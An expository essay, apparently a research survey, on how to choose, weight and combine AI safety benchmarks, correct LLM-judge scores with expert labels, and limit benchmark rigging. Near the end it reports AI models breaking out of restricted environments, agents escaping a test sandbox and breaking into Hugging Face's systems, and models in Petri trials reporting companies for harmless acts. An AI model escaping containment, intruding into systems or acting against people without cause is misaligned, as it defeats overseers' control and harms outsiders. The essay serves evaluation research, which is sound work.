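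A selection method that favours benchmarks with little overlap can also select saturated ones by mistake. Once every leading model scores about 99% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so they correlate weakly with results on other benchmarks.

### Tests that rank nobody

A safety benchmark may still be worth running when every model gets a perfect score. If every current model refuses to help make a nerve agent, scores on a test of such requests have no variance. The test doesn't help rank models and has no correlation with expert ratings or any other benchmark, so every statistical method described above would drop it. But a developer would still want to know about the first model that failed it.

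The same thing happens to single items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 items that had no valid answers or on which all models got the same result. That was reasonable for comparing those models. But even if all 192 models pass an item, up to about 1.5% of similar future models could still fail it (the upper end of a 95% interval). Future models may also be less similar, particularly if they are more capable.

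Hazards need a selection of their own, starting from a list of what could go wrong instead of a table of scores. A developer can apply greedy selection to such a list by repeatedly adding the benchmark that tests the most hazards not yet tested. The number of hazards tested is submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies. Suppose there are six hazards and three candidates:

| Candidate | Hazards tested |
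|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Q | 1, 2, 3 |
| R | 4, 5, 6 |

Greedy selection picks P first, and P plus any second benchmark covers at most five of the six hazards, while Q and R together cover all six. Missing one hazard in six is well within the guarantee, but it would be unacceptable if that hazard were biological weapons.

The simplest way to protect mandatory tests is to include them first and use greedy selection only for the remaining places. Smola notes that facility location remains submodular when the selection starts with a fixed set. A test for a rare hazard works better as a separate pass-or-fail result than as part of an average, where a single serious failure would barely show.

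### Reading the items

A benchmark's name and categories are unreliable guides to which hazards it tests, so someone has to read it. A developer can search the suite's items for each hazard on the list, read a sample of the matches, and ask a specialist whether a model that fails those items would really help someone do harm and which steps of the harmful activity no item covers. For example, a suite might have hundreds of questions about the properties of pathogens but none about getting past the screening of DNA orders.

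Reading through benchmarks cannot replace measuring how their scores correlate, because similar content doesn't guarantee similar results. Sha and Zhao tried to predict how similar the results on two BigCodeBench tasks would be from the software libraries the tasks share, their difference in difficulty and the length of their solutions. Together, these features explained only 10.6% of the variation in similarity. Tests with different content can also produce similar results. Scores on the Python, Java and JavaScript categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard correlate at up to 0.84.

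When the two checks disagree, the choice depends on the suite's purpose. Two benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons may rank current models identically, as Gray Swan's two misuse tests did for three models. One of them is enough to rank the models, but the developer needs both to cover the hazards, because a future model could pass one and fail the other.

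## How should the scores be weighted and combined?

A plain average gives the most influence to the property with the most benchmarks. Suppose experts care equally about two unrelated properties, refusal of harmful requests and honesty. Each benchmark correlates 0.7 with one property across models, and the rest of its score is independent noise. With two benchmarks for each property, the average of all four correlates 0.81 with the experts' overall judgment. Adding six more refusal benchmarks lowers that correlation to 0.80. With 20 benchmarks for refusal and two for honesty, it is 0.75, and honesty accounts for only 1% of the variance in the combined score.

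The extra benchmarks are still useful because they measure refusal more precisely. To benefit from them, the developer can average the benchmarks for each property separately, put the two averages on a common scale and give them equal weight. Agreement is then 0.88 with eight refusal benchmarks and two for the other property, and 0.89 with 20 and two.

### Equal weights, overall or by group

Most rules give each model a weighted sum of its scores, $S = \sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the score on benchmark $i$ and $w_i$ is that benchmark's weight. Equal weighting sets every $w_i$ to $1/n$ for $n$ benchmarks and needs no data beyond the scores, but the scores have to be on a common scale first. In an average of raw percentages, a benchmark with a standard deviation of 20 points has ten times the influence of one with a standard deviation of 2. Standardising fixes this but can magnify noise,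 for example on a saturated benchmark where all the models score between 98% and 99%. Evaluators can also average ranks, but Longjohn and colleagues note that ranks discard the distances between models.

Weighting groups equally gives each benchmark a weight of $w_i = 1/(Gn_g)$, where $G$ is the number of groups and $n_g$ is the number of benchmarks in its group. The result depends on who draws up the groups. If the developer in the example splits refusal into chemical and cyber groups, refusal gets two thirds of the weight again. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of AI agents such as robots, gives each of its four groups a quarter of the weight. It acknowledges that none of its 22 weights is based on data, and recommends ranking systems under at least three sets of weights and flagging any whose rank changes.

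### Lower weights for near-duplicates

An evaluator can also reduce the weight of benchmarks that resemble others in the suite, without defining groups. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use a language model to turn each benchmark's description into a vector and measure the angle $d_{ij}$ between each pair of vectors. The weights are

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-d_{ij}^2/2h^2}}$$

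where $h$ sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. The sum includes the benchmark itself, which contributes 1. A benchmark unlike any other therefore has a weight of 1 before rescaling, and two identical ones have a weight of one half each. The weights change smoothly with distance. According to *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), some earlier schemes handle exact copies but offer no guarantee once a copy contains even a little noise.

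Lin and Lin tested their rule on scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, with only 10% of the possible scores present. They added four duplicates of one benchmark and recalculated the ranking, then did the same for seven other benchmarks. Models moved by an average of 5.9 places when ranked by a plain average of standardised scores, 1.9 places with equal weights and an adjustment for each benchmark's difficulty, and 0.6 places when the similarity weights replaced the equal ones.

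Similarity weighting can fail when models have different missing scores. If a model has a score for only one of five identical listings, that test gets a fifth of its intended weight in the model's combined score. When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had the copies, similarity weights moved models slightly more than equal weights did (0.76 places compared with 0.68). Calculating similarity only among the benchmarks for which each model has scores cut the movement to 0.15 places.

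Similarity weights protect a ranking against repeated entries, but Lin and Lin found no clear gain in accuracy. The average correlation with rankings on withheld benchmarks was 0.80 with or without similarity weights. The rule mainly discounts benchmarks whose descriptions are nearly the same, so 20 refusal benchmarks with clearly different descriptions would keep most of their combined influence.

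Measuring similarity by the correlations between scores would solve that problem in the two-property example, where it gives the best possible weights. But a benchmark of pure noise doesn't correlate with the others, so it would get the largest weight. Adding such a benchmark to the suite of eight and two would lower agreement from 0.88 to 0.77.

### Factor scores

Factor scores weight each benchmark by how strongly it correlates with the main factor in the score table. They require scores from many models but don't require expert ratings. If the main factor is the property that experts care about, this weighting gives noisy benchmarks less influence.

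In the two-property example, however, factor scores do worse than equal weights. With eight benchmarks for refusal and two for honesty, the first principal component reflects only refusal, so honesty gets no weight and agreement falls to 0.67. The method finds what the benchmarks have most in common, which depends on what developers chose to test.

How missing scores are handled also affects the result. In Lin and Lin's data, filling the gaps with column averages and taking the first component gave a correlation of 0.65 with rankings on withheld benchmarks. A factor model fitted only to the scores present, with a separate baseline for each benchmark, reached 0.82, but this was not significantly better than equal weights with the difficulty adjustment.

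### Weights fitted to expert ratings

With expert ratings $y_m$ for a set of models, an analyst can estimate the weights by regression. To limit overfitting, the analyst can shrink them towards their average $\bar{w}$ by minimising

$$\sum_m \Bigl(y_m - \sum_i w_i z_{mi}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i (w_i-\bar{w})^2$$

With $\lambda$ at zero, this is ordinary regression. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become equal. The analyst picks the value of $\lambda$ that best predicts the ratings of models left out of the fitting.

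The difficulty is getting enough ratings. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that simple weights often beat fitted ones in small samples. His examples come from psychology, and three of them show how the comparison can go either way:

| Outcome to predict | People | Predictors | Correlation, equal weights | Correlation, fitted weights on new people |
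|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights performed best only in the largest sample. According to Dawes, fitting weights requires 15 to 20 observations per predictor, so sixteen benchmarks would require 240 to 320 models with expert ratings.

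The two-property example gives a similar answer. With eight benchmarks for one property, two for the other, and error-free expert ratings of 20 models, ordinary regression would have an R squared of about 0.46 on new models. Weighting all ten benchmarks equally would raise this to 0.60, and weighting the two groups equally would raise it to 0.74. Averaging each group first and then fitting two weights would give 0.73, so grouping removes most of the overfitting.

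Simple weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the combined score, provided the benchmarks do not conflict. For two uncorrelated tests $X$ and $Y$, the sums $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ correlate at 0.80. If $X$ and $Y$ correlate at 0.5, the two sums correlate at 0.93. If $X$ and $Y$ correlate at −0.7, as tests of refusal and over-refusal do approximately, the sums correlate at only 0.23. Equal weights are therefore a safe default for tests that broadly agree, but the choice of weights matters a great deal for tests that conflict.

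### Asking experts for the weights

Experts can also state how much each property should count. This needs no ratings of models, but the experts may disagree. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullet the police should use. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which effects mattered, and ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those effects: how well it stopped an attacker, how badly it injured and how much it endangered bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The city council accepted the bullet that scored highest, which stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury.

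Separating the two jobs mattered more than the weights. Ballistics experts had no special authority to decide how to trade an officer's safety against a bystander's, just as a virologist has none to decide how many refused homework questions are worth one blocked weapons request. Most of the bullets could also be eliminated before anyone set a weight, because another bullet was at least as good on both main effects and better on one. That left eight. Evaluators can remove models from a comparison in the same way.

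Another method infers the weights from experts' overall ratings. In one of Dawes's examples, graduate students' predictions of other students' grades had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas fitted to those predictions reached 0.50, because a formula applies the same weights every time, and equal weights reached 0.60. But grades exist independently of the judges' opinions. Where expert judgement is itself the standard, the suite has to match the experts' implicit weights, so Dawes's result is not a reason to replace them with equal weights.

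### How much the weights change a ranking

Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The model that leads under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics. It lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models led at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal and in 63% when they were extreme. This is consistent with Dawes, because two weightings can rank thousands of models almost identically and still put different models first. A claim that a model ranks first should therefore include the weights used.

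Sha and Zhao also proved a limit on how well a weighted average can follow two benchmarks at once. For benchmarks with a correlation of $\rho$, the equally weighted sum of standardised scores has a covariance of $1+\rho$ with each benchmark and a variance of $2(1+\rho)$. Its correlation with each is therefore

$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

An equal-weight average of two standardized scores correlates equally with both, and any other positive weights raise one correlation only by lowering the other. In the subset of 188 mostly well-known models where MATH and MuSR correlate at −0.64, no average of the two can correlate above 0.42 with both. Across all the leaderboard's models, where they correlate at about +0.5, the limit is 0.87. For refusal and over-refusal, which correlate at −0.7, the limit is 0.39.

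The average can still be useful when the limit is low. If models differ both in how readily they refuse and in how well they recognise harm, averaging the two tests cancels much of the difference in refusal and leaves the difference in recognising harm, which may be what the experts want to know. But readers can't work out from the average how a model behaves on either test.

### When an average is the wrong rule

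In the earlier example of danger scores and refusal thresholds, a model with a threshold of 0.5 refuses 93% of harmful requests and answers 69% of harmless ones. With a threshold of 1.5, it refuses 69% and answers 93%. Both versions average 81%, but the first helps with 7% of harmful requests and the second with 31%. A company that runs a homework tutor and one that screens orders for a chemical supplier would choose different versions, but the average doesn't distinguish between them.

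Averages also let good results offset a dangerous one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen under any weighted average with positive weights, although the weights affect how large the offset can be. For example, with five equally weighted properties, a model that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on biological weapons averages 0.8, ahead of a model that scores 0.7 on everything. The paper concludes that evaluators may use a combined score to rank systems that have met the critical requirements, but should not use it to decide whether systems meet them.

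A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, only partly solves the problem. It gives the first model a score of zero, but if that model scored 0.2 on biological weapons instead of 0, its geometric mean would be 0.72 and it would rank first again.

### Minimums, thresholds and profiles

Taking the lowest score makes offsetting impossible. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, applied a version of this to 18 models and 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks. They rewrote each item in several ways and also placed it in a realistic working scenario. One score averages the results for all the versions, and the other takes the worst result for each item and averages those. Switching to the worst case lowered scores by 15 to 37 points and separated some models that had looked alike:

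| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Some of the drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each of five versions safely would answer all five safely only 59% of the time. A human rater also judged that 17% of a sample of rewritten items no longer tested the same harm. The worst-case score still averages over items, so a model can make up for failures on one hazard with good results on another.

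Taking the minimum over whole benchmarks avoids that, but it understates the model's true score by more as the suite grows. If a model's true score is 90 on every benchmark and each measurement has a standard error of 3, the lowest of ten scores will average about 85. Doubling the number of benchmarks lowers that average by another point. The margin of error is also harder to calculate. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) notes that the usual approximation fails when two components tie for lowest.

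Thresholds can set a different requirement for each hazard, such as helping with fewer than 1% of requests about nerve agents. But someone has to justify each limit, and short tests often miss failures that rare. Each added test also gives an acceptable model another chance to fail by accident. If the model has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten.

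A profile reports each property separately and leaves the weighting to the reader. On the dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built, the developers xAI and Z.ai have almost the same overall score, at 59.6 and 59.3. But xAI's models score ten points higher on cyber offence, and Z.ai's score about five points higher on loss of control and seven higher on harmful manipulation. However, readers may not know what the scores leave out. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the scores represented, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent.

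An evaluator who needs both a decision and a ranking can combine these rules by applying thresholds to the severe hazards, ranking the models that pass by group-weighted average, and publishing the profile next to the ranking. Longjohn and colleagues also suggest plotting which model leads under every mix of weights and marking where the lead is larger than the statistical error. The error in the difference between two models' scores is often smaller than their separate errors suggest. If their total scores have errors of similar size with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 70% of what it would be if the errors were independent.

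### How easily developers can manipulate a ranking

The rule for combining scores also affects how much a developer gains by training a model on the benchmarks themselves. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treated tasks as voters and models as candidates. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first, assuming that training raises the score on those tasks to 100% and changes nothing else. They used results for 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BBH. The table shows the number for the median model:

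| Rule | MMLU subjects | BBH tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Pairwise majority requires a model to do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task, averaged over tasks.

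A hypothetical suite of 24 tasks shows why win rate is much harder to manipulate than mean score. Suppose a middling model scores 50% and beats half its rivals on every task, while the best of several thousand models averages 75% and may beat 95% of its rivals. If training on a task raises the middling model's score to 100%, its developer can match the leader's mean score by training on 12 tasks, but needs to train on 22 to reach a mean win rate of 95%.

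Win rate offers less protection near the top of the table, where manipulation matters most. On BBH, training on five tasks would put about 1% of models first by mean score, 0.5% by mean win rate and 0.3% by pairwise majority. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer, since real training on leaked items may raise scores only partly and may harm performance elsewhere.

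Mean win rate has its own weakness, which is that it depends on which models are in the table. Suppose model A beats model B on one task and B beats A on another, so they tie. If someone adds a model C that scores between them on the first task and below both on the second, A takes the lead, because it now wins three of its four comparisons while B wins two. A developer could exploit this by submitting extra models. HELM switched from mean win rate to mean scores for its 2025 capabilities leaderboard, partly because of this dependence and partly because small score differences could change the win rate too much.

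Win rate also ignores the size of a safety failure. Against a rival that helps with 1% of weapons requests, a model that helps with 2% and a model that helps with 40% get the same loss. Win rate makes a leaderboard harder to manipulate, but it can't replace thresholds for severe hazards.

Weighting by group has a drawback here too. If a suite has 20 refusal benchmarks and two honesty benchmarks, weighting the groups equally makes each honesty benchmark a quarter of the total score. A developer could then inflate half the score by training on those two tests. Keeping their items private or replacing them regularly is therefore more important than it is for any of the other 20.

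## When is expert review worth more than another benchmark?

Expert review is worth more than another benchmark when the new benchmark would mostly repeat what the suite already measures, or when nobody has written a test for the failure that matters. In the first case, a developer can quantify the tradeoff, because a few expert labels can correct a large set of automated scores.

### Correcting automated scores with a few expert labels

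Suppose a model has answered 10,000 sensitive questions, and its developer wants to know what share of the answers experts would call harmful. An LLM judge can grade all of them, but experts have time for only 200. The developer picks those 200 at random, with these results:

| | Judge says harmful | Judge says safe |
|---|---|---|
| Experts say harmful | 15 | 9 |
| Experts say safe | 3 | 173 |

Experts call 12% of the sample harmful and the judge calls 9% harmful, so the judge's rate is 3 points too low. If the judge calls 8% of the other 9,800 answers harmful, adding those 3 points gives a corrected estimate of 11%. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the random sample is used to measure the judge's average error.

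The developer can also give the judge partial weight:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_L + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_U - \bar{g}_L)$$

Here $\bar{y}_L$ is the experts' average on the labelled answers, and $\bar{g}_L$ and $\bar{g}_U$ are the judge's averages on the labelled and unlabelled answers. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the 11% above. In this example, the estimate is most precise when $\lambda$ is about 0.77. It is then 11.2%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.3 points, compared with 4.5 points using the 200 expert labels alone.

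Statisticians call a cheap, correlated measurement used in this way a control variate. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, is a more general version. The correction requires that the labelled answers be a random sample (or one with known chances of selection) and that the judge not have learned from their labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for training and correction makes the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. A developer who revises a judge's instructions until its scores match a set of expert scores, as the HelpBench researchers did, therefore needs fresh labels for the correction.

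### What an expert label is worth

When automated scores are plentiful, almost all the remaining error comes from the part of the expert ratings that the judge can't predict. With the best $\lambda$, this part has a share $1-R^2$ of the variance, where $R$ is the correlation between judge and experts across the answers. So $n$ expert labels are as precise as

$$\frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

labels without a judge. An $R$ of 0.50 makes each label worth 1.33, an $R$ of 0.63 makes it worth 1.67, and an $R$ of 0.71 makes it worth 2.

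Real judges vary widely in how well they agree with people. The judge in SIM-VAIL correlated 0.49 with a doctor's rating of the same exchange, which would make each doctor's label worth about 1.3 labels. HelpBench's judge had a correlation of 0.85, which would make each label worth 3.6 if the judge did as well on new answers. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between two models' answers. If both answers win equally often and the judge errs equally in both directions, $R$ is 0.37 and each human label is worth 1.16.

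The formula also puts a price on extra graders. Suppose several automated graders score the same answers, and each correlates 0.5 with the experts and with every other grader. Their average then follows the earlier formula for agreement, with all correlations now taken across answers. (A benchmark made of different questions can't be priced this way, but its scoring rule can if it works on the existing answers.)

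*Metric Match* (2026) reports that expert labelling by oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour. Assuming an oncologist labels twelve answers an hour, each label costs up to about $42. In *FLOWSTEP* (2026), a study of software automation, language models judged 350 samples for a total of between $0.07 and $1.41. At the higher price, one model would cost about $40 to grade 10,000 answers.

| Graders per answer | R | 300 expert labels are worth | Expert labels saved by the added graders | Value of those labels | Cost of running the added graders |
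|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 400 | 100 | $4,200 | $40 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 500 | 75 | $3,100 | $120 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 567 | 40 | $1,700 | $480 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 600 | 18 | $700 | No limit |

At these prices, sixteen graders are worth running, but all further graders together could save only about $700 per model. The table also leaves out the cost of developing graders. If the last twelve cost $20,000 to develop, they would recover that cost only after about seventeen models.

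Good graders make expert time more valuable. With four of them, the twelve answers an expert labels in an hour add as much precision as 20 labels would without graders.

### Which answers should the experts label?

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. If a cheap rating costs $c_g$ and an expert one costs $c_h$, the best share of answers to send to experts is

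$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the expert ratings and $M$ is the average squared difference between the two raters. If $M$ is half of $V$, the prices above give a share of about 1%. A budget of $8,000 would then pay for some 19,000 automated ratings and 190 expert labels, with 99% of the money going to the experts.

If $M$ is about as large as $V$, the best choice under the formula is to have experts rate everything. But this version of the formula always gives the judge full weight, so an informative judge that scores on the wrong scale may look useless until someone rescales its scores.

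Experts can also concentrate on the answers where the judge is likely to be wrong. The best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, capped at 100%. If that error is sixteen times as large for long technical answers as for short refusals, experts should label the long answers four times as often. The estimate divides each correction by the answer's chance of selection, so the oversampled group doesn't get too much weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this sampling method helps most when answers differ greatly in difficulty. The developer has to know in advance roughly where the judge will fail.

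Dividing expert checks badly among groups of answers can give a less accurate estimate than choosing answers at random. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) sorted GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions into bands by the model's stated confidence, then simulated checks of 200 answers. The typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from each band, about 2.8 with a simple random sample, and 2.5 when they sampled in proportion to the size of each band. Equal allocation did worst because it wasted many of the checks on small bands.

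To compare two models, experts should rate both models' answers to the same prompts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) that the share of labels saved is then the squared correlation, across prompts, between the difference in the models' automated scores and the difference in their human ratings. In their tests on six sets of machine translations, using different prompts for the two systems raised the variance of the corrected comparison by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the data set.

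Gao and colleagues also showed that automated scores can mislead when used alone. With one LLM-based metric, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Correction with human ratings brought this close to 95%. But with few labels, the standard significance test could give too many false positives, and a permutation test was more reliable.

A developer must also decide how many experts should label each answer. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations based on human ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and similar judgements. If the aim is to check models against the majority view, adding answers helps more than adding raters. Capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per answer. About 1,000 ratings in total could give reproducible comparisons if divided well between answers and raters,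 but a larger number could still give unreliable ones if divided badly. Rare hazards may require many more answers.

### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

The largest reductions in expert labeling require a judge that is better at judging than the model is at its task. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the model succeeds, $R^2$ is at most 0.5. Correcting the judge's scores can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed, even with unlimited automated scores.

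Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are harmful, and the judge agrees with experts on 90 of the 100. The most useful judge with that agreement rate catches all ten harmful answers but also flags ten safe ones. Its $R^2$ is 0.44, so each expert label is worth as much as 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses five harmful answers and flags five safe ones, it still agrees on 90, but its $R^2$ is 0.20 and each label is worth only 1.25. A judge that flags ten answers at random would flag the correct number and agree with experts on about 82, but it would not reduce the number of expert labels needed.

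When failures are rare in a safety test, an automated judge can't easily cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. GPT-6.2 Astra gave chemical misuse help in 1.4% of attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a judge would have to agree with experts on more than 98.6% of answers to cut the labels by that much.

Without expert labels, a model that is better than its judge can also lose points for correct answers. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. A scores 95 and B scores 90 when marked against the judge's answers, even though B got more questions right.

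The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, a random sample of expert labels and an unbiased estimate of one model's average score. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method. They also found that the limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, each expert label can be worth up to four.

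In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the possible gain was often well below a factor of two. With pass-or-fail scores, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With probabilities, it slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model that was about 5% less accurate. Larger gains are most likely where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised grader.

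### Later tests of the limit

Choi and colleagues tested a different correction in 2026. It estimates how often the judge accepts correct answers ($s$) and wrong ones ($\alpha$), then converts the share it accepts overall ($q$) into an accuracy of

$$\theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, 40% of wrong ones and 84% of all answers, the model's accuracy is (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 80%. Dividing by 0.55 magnifies the errors in all three estimates. The denominator is small for a judge that accepts nearly everything, so estimating accuracy with it takes many expert labels, even if the judge is usually right.

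Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro. Only six of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model reduced the number of human labels needed, and in the best of them each human label was as informative as 1.45 labels without a judge. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as having people check the answers directly.

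These results are partly due to the method, because prediction-powered inference can reduce an unhelpful judge's weight to zero. But Choi and colleagues left out the cost of finding enough wrong answers for the estimates, so the real savings would be smaller. The six useful combinations would pay for themselves once a human label cost more than $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the combination, so all six would be worth using at $42 per label.

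*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes the sampling assumption by letting earlier results determine which pair of models people compare next, which previous methods mostly did not allow. This can direct human labels to closely matched models, but it doesn't make the judge's scores correlate more strongly with human ratings. The factor of two is therefore still a sensible planning figure for leading models, unless a developer has measured a higher correlation on similar answers.

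### How developers divide the work in 2026

Automated suites are cheap enough to run on many versions of a model, but specialists usually have limited time and see only a few versions, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test some models before release, using both automated tasks and attacks by their own staff.

Developers rely on staff judgement when their tests no longer distinguish between models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had saturated most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy in AI research, so the company relied partly on a survey of its own researchers. The researchers knew the model well from daily work, but there were few of them, and they were judging their own employer's model.

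Testing also continues after a model enters use. In 2026, OpenAI reported that a new model behaved in ways during internal use that earlier tests had not shown. It broke out of restricted environments to pursue narrow goals, and some sequences of its actions suggested misaligned behaviour even though each action looked harmless alone. A benchmark that grades one answer at a time would miss such a sequence.

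### Automated auditing

Automated auditing tools do part of the search for unexpected behaviour. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One model then acts it out with the model under test over several turns, and an LLM judge scores the conversations so that people can choose which to read. Bloom, released that December, starts from a behaviour instead, generates many scenarios that might produce it, and measures how often and how strongly it appears.

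Anthropic compared Bloom's scores with people's scores for 40 conversations. The best of eleven judge models reached a Spearman correlation of 0.86. For a sample that size, the 95% interval is about 0.75 to 0.92, and choosing the best of eleven tends to overstate the correlation. The correlation is across conversations rather than models, so it doesn't show that Bloom ranks models as experts would.

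If the correlation is between 0.75 and 0.86, each expert label used with the tool is worth 2.3 to 3.8 labels without it. That is a substantial saving for a behaviour the researcher has already named. The correlation doesn't measure how often the tool fails to create the circumstances in which a model would misbehave, because people rated only the conversations the tool produced.

### Benchmarks or close reading?

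The strongest argument for benchmarks is that every model gets the same questions. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, expects them to remain important because people want to know quickly whether a new model is better than the last. His colleague Greg Burnham accepts that benchmarks may help answer a shrinking share of the questions people have about AI, but thinks the total amount people can learn from them is growing.

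Expert reviews are much harder to repeat than automated benchmarks. *EuroExec* (2026), which had people evaluate models on executive decisions, notes that other evaluators would produce different numbers, and that extending the results to newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. If one group of experts reviews this year's model and another reviews next year's, a change in the ratings may reflect the reviewers rather than the models. Having the new group rate some of the old answers would help separate the two, but would take more expert time.

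Reading the record of a model's actions can show how it got its score, which the score alone doesn't. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A high score on that test would have looked like evidence of capability, but the record of the agents' actions revealed a serious security incident. Reading can also change what a result means. In Petri's first trials, some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the sea, so a count of reports alone would have overstated how well they recognised wrongdoing.

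Such cases show that qualitative study can find failures that don't show up in a score, but they don't show how often this happens, because people publicise the failures they find and there is no comparable list of the ones expert readers missed. Like short tests, expert reading also tends to miss rare failures. An expert who reads 200 randomly chosen conversations has only an 18% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one conversation in a thousand. Automated search can examine far more conversations, provided its judge recognises the failure.

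The two sides disagree more about which failures matter most than about method. If the main dangers are already known, additional money should usually go to measuring them precisely, using automated scores and enough expert labels to correct those scores. If nobody has described the main dangers, more precise scores on existing tests won't reveal them, and expert time is better spent on open-ended attacks and reading.

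Close reading by experts can also lead to new benchmarks. Burnham recommends trying a task by hand on a current model, to see how far it gets, before building a test around the task. An expert who finds a new failure can likewise check by hand whether it recurs and, if it does, turn it into a test to run on every later model.
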